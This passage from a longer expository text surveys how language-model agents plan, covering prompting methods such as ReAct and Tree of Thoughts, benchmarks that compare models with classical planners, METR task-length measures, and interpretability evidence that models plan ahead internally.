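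A small household task can illustrate all of them. An agent has to put a clean mug on the desk. It can go to a place, take an object, wash it at the sink and put it down. The only mug is dirty and is on the coffee table, but the agent doesn't know this unless someone tells it.

### Writing the whole plan first

By 2022, researchers had found that a language model solves more problems if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", which leads the model to write out its reasoning. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this prompt on OpenAI's GPT-3, which got 46 of 100 arithmetic problems wrong. They attributed 27 of the errors to misunderstanding, 12 to missing steps and 7 to faulty calculation. To prevent missing steps, they replaced the sentence with an instruction to "devise a plan to solve the problem" and then carry it out step by step. The model writes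 the plan and the solution in one response, and then gives the final answer alone in response to a second prompt.

For the mug, the response might begin with a plan to take a mug from the cupboard, wash it at the sink and put it on the desk. The model then expands this plan into actions, starting with "go to the cupboard". The cupboard contains no mug, but the model writes all the actions before anyone looks inside. The plan is therefore open-loop and based on a guess about what is in the kitchen. The method suits arithmetic better, because the problem already contains all the information the model needs.

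Across six sets of arithmetic problems, the new prompt raised average accuracy from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, which also included instructions to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results, reached 76.7%, so the specific advice about arithmetic added more than the request for a plan. Wang and colleagues also had the model solve each problem ten times and took the most common answer. On one set of school problems, this raised the longer prompt's accuracy from 58.7% to 73.7%. The step-by-step prompt reached 70.7% with the same voting, so voting improved accuracy much more than planning did.

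### Alternating thoughts and actions

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets the model look at the results as it goes. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe it as a larger set of actions. An ordinary agent has a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which picks an action aₜ given the context cₜ, the record of everything it has seen and done. ReAct extends the available actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. An action from L is called a thought. It changes nothing in the world and only makes the context longer:

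cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

The loop runs as follows:

1. The program gives the model the task, one or more worked examples and the record so far.
2. The model writes a thought, an action or both.
3. The program carries out any action and adds the resulting observation to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

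On the mug task, the record might look like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find a mug, wash it, put it on the desk. Mugs are usually in cupboards. | go to cupboard | The cupboard contains plates. |
| No mug here. Try the coffee table next. | go to coffee table | There is a dirty mug. |
| | take mug | The agent holds the mug. |
| The mug is dirty, so wash it before going to the desk. | go to sink | The sink is empty. |
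| | wash mug | The mug is clean. |
| | go to desk | The desk has space. |
| | put mug on desk | The task is complete. |

The first thought contains an explicit plan with three subgoals. The wrong guess about the cupboard wastes one action, and the model then adjusts the plan. Some rows have no thought because, in household tasks, the model itself determines when to write one.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM, a large Google model, in ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes with tasks much like this one. For each type of task, they took three solved games and wrote thoughts between the actions. Each prompt contained two of these games. The model completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six such prompts, and 45% with the best prompt that had the same actions but no thoughts. A program trained to imitate 100,000 expert games for each type of task completed 37%. ReAct's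 average over the six prompts was 57%, so its success depended heavily on the choice of examples.

The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. When the researchers limited them to the state of the room and what remained to be done, the best result fell to 53%. But on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for a chain of thought without searching. It sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

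*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld result. Based on its experiments, it attributes the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. An example about cleaning a plate and putting it on a shelf already has the sequence that the mug task needs: find, take, wash, put down. If the model mainly adapts such an example, much of the plan comes from the person who wrote the example. The original comparison still shows that thoughts in the examples helped PaLM, but not that they helped by working as plans.

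### Searching over thoughts

ReAct follows a single line of action, so it can recover from a mistake only if the world allows it. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, have the model consider several continuations before it commits to one. The model both proposes thoughts and judges them, while a program controls the search:

1. The program starts with the problem and no steps.
2. For each partial solution it has kept, the model proposes several possible next thoughts.
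3. The model rates each new partial solution, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
4. The program keeps the b highest-rated ones and discards the others.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the model writes an answer from the best one.

This is a beam search, like the one used to extract plans from Q-values, but with the model's ratings in place of the learned values. The search takes no actions, so someone has to tell the model where the mug is. Suppose the model proposes carrying the mug to the sink, carrying it to the desk or leaving it on the table, and rates these "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". With b = 2, the program keeps the first two. In the next round, the model rates washing the mug at the sink high and putting it down dirty on the desk low. The third round adds carrying the clean mug to the desk.

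The best-known test is the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 hard games with an ordinary chain of thought, and about 60% of its attempts had failed after the first step. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 45% when it kept one partial solution at each step (b = 1) and 74% when it kept five (b = 5).

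More computation does not explain the whole difference. With 100 chain-of-thought attempts per game, the model solved 49% of games, counting a game as solved if any attempt was right. The model generated about 6,700 tokens per game in those attempts and about 5,500 in the search, although the search cost more ($0.74 per game, compared with $0.47).

The researchers also gave the two roles to different models. With GPT-4 proposing and the weaker GPT-3.5 judging, the system solved 64% of games. With the roles reversed it solved 31%, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings in this game.

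In small crosswords, bad ratings did more damage. The program used depth-first search, which follows the most promising option until the model judges the position impossible, then goes back to try another. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought and 20% for a version that could not go back. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct positions because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". When the program ignored these rejections, it got fewer words right overall but completed three crosswords that the normal version could not solve.

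Tree of Thoughts makes two of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning easy to check, because the model writes down its evaluation of each option and the program always acts on those evaluations. Both are properties of the model and the program together, so they don't establish that the model plans when it works alone.

### Daily plans from stored memories

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) built a simulated town with 25 characters controlled by ChatGPT. When the model was asked only what a character should do next, the character might have lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Each choice looked reasonable on its own, but the sequence did not. The researchers therefore gave every character a written plan for the day and a database of memories in ordinary language.

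The database soon becomes too large for a prompt, so the program selects memories by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it stores the memory. Relevance measures how similar the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. If a character is looking for a mug, the memory of leaving one on the coffee table last night might score 0.9 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 2.0. A quarrel on the same evening is more important but irrelevant to the task, so it might score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.0 = 1.8.

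The model then plans each day in increasing detail. It receives a description of the character and a summary of the previous day, and writes five to eight activities for the new day. It divides these into hour-long pieces and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. "Tidy the study" at 9:00 might become "fetch the mug from the coffee table" at 9:00, "wash it" at 9:05 and "put it on the desk" at 9:10. At every time step, the program describes what the character sees and prompts the model to decide whether the character should react. If the sink is leaking at 9:05, the model can decide that the character should repair it, and it then rewrites the plan from that time onwards. The program also stores plans in the database so that it can retrieve them later.

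Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. They converted the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. The full system scored 29.9, and people paid to write answers for the characters scored 23.0. Without reflections, which are general conclusions that the model draws from its memories, the system scored 26.9. Removing the plans as well lowered this to 25.6. Access to plans made a fairly small difference, but the experiment probably understates the effect of planning, because every version answered from memories of days that the full system had planned.

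Believable answers also don't guarantee plans that work. One character invited twelve others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, four said they were interested but had not planned to attend that day.

### One model in several roles

Language models sometimes propose a move that they correctly call impossible when asked about it separately. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore split planning into six roles, each with its own prompt and up to three examples. All six prompts go to GPT-4:

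- The task decomposer sets a subgoal.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The monitor checks them against the rules and explains any mistake to the actor.
- The predictor describes the state that an action would lead to.
- The evaluator estimates how many steps remain from that state.
- The orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached the subgoal or the goal.

In the mug example, the subgoal might be a clean mug. Suppose the agent starts in the hall and the actor proposes washing the mug. The monitor rejects this because the agent isn't holding it. The actor then proposes going to the coffee table or to the desk. The evaluator counts three more steps to the subgoal from the coffee table (take the mug, go to the sink and wash it) and four from the desk, so the program adds "go to the coffee table" to the plan. It carries out no actions until the orchestrator confirms that the whole plan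 reaches the goal. This is another open-loop plan, but it is based on predicted results.

The main test was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs under certain rules. With three disks, the system solved almost seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when asked directly, and it also beat Tree of Thoughts. The system never proposed an illegal move, but when Mondal and colleagues removed the monitor, 31% of moves were illegal and the success rate fell more than when they removed any other part they tested. Checking individual moves therefore contributed more than looking ahead, although removing the tree search also reduced performance.

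### What stays outside the model

In each method, the model writes the text and an ordinary program does the rest. The table shows how they divide the work.

| Method | The model writes | The program handles | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | Plan and solution | Two fixed prompts | The model ends its response |
| ReAct | Thoughts and actions | Carrying out actions and recording the results | The model's finishing action or a step limit |
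| Tree of Thoughts | Candidate thoughts and ratings | Search order, partial solutions and what to discard | A fixed depth or a step limit |
| Generative agents | Plans, importance ratings and reactions | Memories, their selection and the clock | The end of the simulation |
| Six-role planner | Subgoals, actions, checks, predictions and estimates | Tree search and the growing plan | The orchestrator's reply or a maximum length |

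*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares such systems with older models of the mind. It describes a language model's weights as implicit knowledge of how to act and the surrounding code as explicit knowledge. People can read and change the code, but it handles only the situations its designers expected. The weights are hard to interpret but work better in unfamiliar situations. The paper recommends using code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as a tree search for a model that commits too early.

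The code can be simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives a complete ReAct-style loop in 18 lines. The program repeatedly asks the model which tool to use, runs that tool and records the output. It stops when the model chooses "finish" or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

### Where the planning knowledge comes from

In a discussion of planning several steps ahead, Sun cites his work with Sessions alongside Tree of Thoughts and generative agents. Sun and Sessions's method and prompted language models both use a neural network to produce readable plans, but they draw on different knowledge. Sun and Sessions's agents start with no knowledge of a task and learn by acting, and their Q-values summarise the rewards that followed. A language model can write "mugs are usually in cupboards" without acting in a kitchen, because it was trained on what many people have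 written about kitchens.

Prompting lets a language model plan before it takes its first action, whereas a reinforcement learner may need thousands of attempts. ReAct beat a program trained on 100,000 games with only two worked examples per prompt, but that comparison leaves out the enormous amount of text that PaLM, the language model it used, had learned from.

What a language model learns from text can be wrong for a particular place. In Park and colleagues' town, some characters walked into an occupied one-person bathroom in the student dormitory, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. A reinforcement learner would have learned this rule if breaking it reduced its reward. Q-values improve with practice, but the prompting methods leave the model's weights unchanged. An observation can correct the model's text for the rest of the task, but a model that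 wrongly rejects "agend" in one crossword is likely to reject it again in the next.

A language model also already has words for cupboards, mugs and washing, whereas Konidaris and colleagues' robot had to form its own symbols, such as "symbol4" for a closed cupboard. Anyone can therefore read the model's plans immediately. Someone still has to connect the words to actions. ALFWorld's designers built it to accept commands such as "go to" and "take". Park and colleagues described every room and object in their town in words, and used an ordinary route-finding program to move the characters.

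People often supply part of the planning knowledge as well. Researchers wrote the thoughts in ReAct's examples, and the task decomposer for the Tower of Hanoi received a known strategy for dividing the puzzle into smaller ones. GPT-4 also did better when given this strategy without the six roles, though still worse than the full system. Writing a hint in English takes much less effort than formally describing every action, as Buridan's programmer had to do, but both give the system knowledge that it did not learn by acting.

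A prompted plan can influence what the model does because it enters the model's input before the model acts. An extracted plan comes too late to influence the policy it was extracted from. For example, Yao and colleagues note that people can redirect a ReAct agent by editing its thoughts.

### What agents still use

ReAct's loop has become the standard design for coding agents, which write and test software. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found a version of the loop in the source code of all eleven coding agents it examined. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that four widely used agents, Cline, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, run the loop as a simple sequence without tree search.

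Some coding agents still write a plan first, in an optional stage called plan mode. In the terminal agent OpenDev, a separate planner with read-only access to the code writes a plan for the user to approve, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026). The main agent then carries out the plan in the usual loop, and the user can return to plan mode if something unexpected happens. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a similar mode, which the software company added so that developers could review the proposed actions. OpenAI's Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan, according to *MDGYM* (2026). These stages let the user see the plan, which an instruction to think first does not necessarily do.

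Systems also still use external memory, often in a simpler form than a database with scores. Codex reads instructions from files named AGENTS.md, which it chooses by their location in the project's folders. Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md files for a similar purpose. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 1.6% of Claude Code's program is AI decision logic. The rest includes safety controls and code that handles tools and manages what goes into the prompt.

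Reasoning models mostly don't need to be told to plan or think step by step, because they learn during training to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* calls its o-series reasoning models "the planners". The company advised users not to tell them to think step by step, since they already do, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. For its later model GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and leaving out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

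A reasoning model can also do much of what Tree of Thoughts did with a program. Within one chain of thought, it can list several options, reject one and return to another. But because no outside program enforces the search, the model can rate one option highest and then continue with another, whereas the program in Tree of Thoughts always continues with the highest-rated options.

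## How good are the plans that language models write?

To measure how well language models plan, researchers mostly use problems with a formal description, so that a program can check every step. People can easily check a short plan, such as washing a dirty mug and then putting it on the desk, but a plan of several hundred steps is too long to judge by eye, and one wrong step can ruin it.

### How a program checks a plan

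The most popular test problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and has four actions. A block is clear if no other block is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | What must hold before it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty |
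| unstack x from y | x is on y and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds x, and y is clear |
| stack x on y | The hand holds x, and y is clear | x is on y and clear, y is not clear, and the hand is empty |

A plan validator begins with a list of the facts that are initially true. For each action in the plan, it checks that every precondition is on the list, then adds the facts that the action makes true and deletes those it makes false. If a precondition is missing, it rejects the plan. After the last action, it checks that the goal is on the list. Most of the studies below use a validator called VAL.

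Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests for language models, give an example with four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. This plan works:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put down yellow.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

Suppose a model leaves out the second step. After the first action, the hand holds the yellow block. The hand can pick up the orange block only if that block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. The orange block is clear and on the table, but the hand is not empty, so the validator rejects the whole plan.

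Such gaps are easy to miss because a person carrying out the plan would put yellow down without thinking. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gives "stack a on b" as a complete plan for a state in which the hand is empty. Under the standard rules, the hand has to pick up block a first.

The plan that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for the four blocks also included taking red off blue and putting it on the table before moving orange. Those two actions are pointless but legal, so the plan is valid, though not the shortest. A validator checks a plan only against the description, so a valid plan can still fail if a real robot hand sometimes drops blocks.

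### The case against language models

PlanBench's standard set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the rules in English and one solved example. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 34.3% of the problems, and for 14% of a set of problems about delivering packages. Of 50 people who each tried one of the Blocksworld problems, 39 succeeded. Training the older GPT-3 on solved problems raised its score from 1% to only about 20%.

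The researchers then renamed the actions and conditions in the problems. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and "the hand is empty" became "harmony". The prompt still contained every rule, and the change makes no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of words. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% with these names and to 2% with random strings.

An earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a plan by GPT-3 for a disguised problem. The plan begins by attacking object a, which the rules allow only if a is a "planet" (on the table). But in this problem a "craves" object b (is on top of it).

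Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns, because changing the names should not affect reasoning from the stated rules. They divided planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and ordering those actions so that no step spoils another. Language models had learned a great deal about actions from their training text. According to the researchers, this was enough to write a convincing recipe or wedding plan, where the order is easy or the judge is lenient, but not to solve Blocksworld. Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which ran these tests, came to describe this as approximate retrieval, in which a model recalls something similar to the plan it needs instead of constructing a plan from the rules.

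A drop in the score shows that familiar names help, and they probably help people too. The 50 participants saw only the plain version, so the study didn't measure how much the disguise would have lowered their scores. But GPT-4's score fell almost to zero, and it reached only 10% when a later prompt included instructions for translating the strange words back into the usual ones. This is hard to explain if the model could already solve the problems and was only confused by the vocabulary.

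### Reasoning models

Scores rose sharply in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that it solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. No earlier model in the comparison had reached 5% on the misleading names. The researchers now described o1 as an approximate reasoner. However, it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that used the usual names but needed at least 20 steps.

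Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the most thorough comparison with classical planners in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since extended it to newer models. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the task in PDDL and had one attempt, without tools. VAL checked the results. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

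| System | Usual names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than either competition winner, DecStar or Scorpion Maidu, but its lead depends on the mix of problems. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 31 for the best planner. But it solved only 16 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 34 for the best planner, and 15 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22. Using the best of the three planners for each kind of problem would have solved 253 tasks.

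Small differences may also be due to chance, because each model had only one attempt per task. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 delivery tasks with random names and only 30 with the usual names, although random names don't make the tasks easier.

### Do the new models still retrieve their plans?

Random names lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by less than 6%, so this test no longer provides much evidence of retrieval. But the model's reasoning shows that it often recognised the problems, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other kinds, from their structure alone. It could still have drawn on what it had read about them.

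Recognition seems to explain little of the model's high scores. The model solved seven fewer tasks of the four kinds that it never recognised (134, down from 141) and also seven fewer of the kinds it did recognise (97, down from 104). If recognition explained the scores, the first loss should have been far larger. The other models depend more on names. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks and DeepSeek-R1 lost about two fifths.

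Gemini may still be retrieving a general method. In Blocksworld, it often unstacks every block onto the table and then builds the required towers from the bottom up, a well-known method that it could have learned from its training text. To apply the method to a new arrangement, it still has to work out which block is on top, move it and keep track of what has changed, hundreds of times in a row. This is similar to solving equations by a textbook method, which few people would call retrieving the answer.

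In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found further signs that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro works step by step. Summaries of its reasoning list the blocks on top of the one it needs, in order. Its reasoning also grows in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, by about 47 tokens per step. When the researchers rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or tables, the model still solved many large ones, though less reliably.

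High scores on PDDL problems do not carry over to every kind of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on puzzles about properties such as enclosure, order and knots. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.2% on the paper's planning tasks. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.8%. On the easiest planning tasks, it solved 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people.

Names can still make a large difference. In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, the share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% to 40% as they renamed more of the vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy on the disguised versions of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, but it used many more reasoning tokens on them and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

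### Longer plans

In most cases, o1-preview could not write valid plans of more than 20 steps. The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for an elevator. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, a plan of n steps is valid with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, only 13% of 200-step plans would be valid, and an even chance of getting 1,729 steps right requires 99.96%. Real errors are not independent, since a reasoning model can check its work before it writes the plan, so these figures only roughly indicate the accuracy required.

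The models still fail when problems get long enough. In Bohnet and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved some problems with more than 100 blocks, but it failed more often as the problems grew. Many of the failures came after especially long reasoning. At 47 tokens per step, a model would use up an allowance of 65,536 tokens after about 1,400 steps, even on problems as regular as these.

The same tests seem to show a language model beating classical planners by a wide margin. LAMA ran into trouble at about 25 blocks, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved nothing within its limit of 60 seconds. But the researchers had designed the problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

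length = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here n is the number of blocks named in the goal, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. In the four-block example, one block covers orange and none covers red, so the shortest plan has 2 × 1 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 4 steps. The formula works because the best method is always to clear each goal block and then stack them. A short program for these problems could do this at any size without searching. The result therefore shows that the model found a shortcut that general-purpose planners miss, not that it searches better than they do.

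*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 48 Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, in about 102 seconds each, while the planner Fast Downward solved 13 within five minutes. Here too the problems favoured the model, because the researchers picked ones that are hard for classical planners.

### Guarantees, shortest plans and cost

A sound planner returns only valid plans, while a language model can produce an invalid plan worded as confidently as a valid one. Running a validator shows whether a given plan is valid, and a computer can easily check even 1,729 steps. But a validator can't find a plan when the model has failed to, or determine whether one exists.

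Valmeekam and colleagues tested in 2024 whether models recognise impossible problems, using 100 Blocksworld problems that they had made impossible. The o1-preview model recognised 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. When the problems used random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Corrêa and colleagues counted only the valid plans that each system found, so their scores do not measure whether newer models recognise impossible tasks. A complete planner will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it can take a long time. None of the three planners in Corrêa and colleagues' study solved more than 234 of the 360 tasks in half an hour.

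Corrêa and colleagues report that classical planners also keep a clear advantage when the user needs the shortest plan. In Bohnet and colleagues' tests on tasks with many goal blocks, each in a separate tower, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 58% of the time but found the shortest plan only 21% of the time. When two goal blocks shared a tower, it found the shortest plan only 10% of the time, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. These results are less favourable than the paper's own description of the model's successful plans as matching the theoretical minimum.

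Cost remains the clearest objection to planning with language models. In 2024, o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 small problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved all of the same problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argues that a cheaper language model paired with an outside verifier could sometimes match o1 for less money. Prices have changed since then, but language models still need far more computing resources than planners like Fast Downward. Each planner in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison used one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors.

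The extra cost may be worthwhile if nobody has written a formal description of the problem. If a PDDL file already exists, it makes sense to try a classical planner first.

### Finishing long tasks

Most work people give AI agents is not specified in PDDL. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. By January 2026, METR's collection had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

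In METR's original results, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

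METR's measure depends on whether an agent completes a task, so it doesn't show whether the agent wrote a plan or followed one. An agent working on software can run its program, read the error message and correct the mistake. It can also finish a long task by repeatedly choosing a sensible next step, much as the corridor agent reached its goal without any plan. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the model writes an open-loop plan, with no feedback between steps, so one mistake at step 50 spoils all the steps after it.

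In other ways, long tasks are the harder test. PDDL problems come with a complete list of actions and their effects, whereas an agent working on unfamiliar software has to find out which actions are available and what they do. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

The number of hours also does not measure how far ahead a model plans. A task may take a person a whole day because it has hundreds of simple steps or because it depends on one difficult idea. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

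Models have improved most on tasks whose results a program can check. METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by planning. No program can check these designs the way VAL checks plans. METR's researchers judged them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America.

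## Do language models plan without writing the plan down?

VAL can check a plan only if the model writes it out. A language model might also hold a plan in its activations and reveal it one step at a time, as builders of stepwise agents assume. Outputting one token at a time doesn't rule this out, because the model computes far more than the tokens it outputs. A transformer calculates and keeps activations in each layer for every token in its text, and its attention heads can copy information from them when it works on a later token. The activations for one token can therefore hold information about a word that the model will write ten tokens later, even if nothing in between mentions that word.

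Looking ahead can help a model predict the next token. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. The people who wrote the training text often knew how their sentences would end, so a model that can guess the ending can better predict the words that lead up to it.

### Preparing for later tokens

Probes can partly predict later tokens from a model's earlier activations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and some of this happens to help later.

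Training can produce pre-caching because an error at one position also affects how the model learns to compute at earlier positions. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j, and let ∇ᵢℓⱼ be the gradient that measures how changing the computation at position i would affect that error. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, and those with j > i improve later ones. Wu and colleagues removed the terms with j > i and called this myopic training. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but training no longer adapts the computation at those positions to help later predictions. If a myopic model performs much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must benefit from pre-caching.

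They first tried this on an artificial task that requires preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number x and usually only has to repeat it. Occasionally, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers instead. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute each one when the number arrives and store it. When the network had to output the sum 30% of the time, ordinary training gave an error of 0.003 and myopic training gave 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time and never used most of them.

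The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) on 64-token passages. The ordinary model had an error of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that could not use earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In a second set of models, the gap between ordinary and myopic models grew with size, and Wu and colleagues consider it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary training before the myopic training, so part of the gap may reflect how well each one adapted to the change.

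*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. It uses simple predictors trained to read tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of Google's Gemma 2. These predictors relied more on features that serve the current prediction than on pre-cached features. The paper concludes that look-ahead in language models comes from similarities in what different predictions require, rather than from implicit planning.

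That conclusion goes too far if a plan is a representation of future actions that can guide them. Suppose a model represents "rabbit" as the last word of a line before writing it, and this makes the model more likely to write "like a" beforehand. The representation then helps with the current prediction, so it could count as a breadcrumb, but it is also a plan. A stored sine is pre-cached but isn't a plan, because it represents no future action. To find plans, researchers have to look for the representation of a particular future word and change it.

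### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied an opening line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

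To find out, the researchers trained a more interpretable network to imitate the model's internal computation. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a word, a sound or a topic. They traced which features led to "rabbit", then tested the result by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

The important features were active on the line break, before the model had started its own line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model could end the line with "green". Of the positions they tried, the change had an effect only on the line break.

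The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. If the model looked for its rhyme only at the end of the line, suppressing "rabbit" should not change the middle.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It did so even when the word broke the rhyme, as when it followed a first line ending in "light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines written under the "rabbit" injection ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

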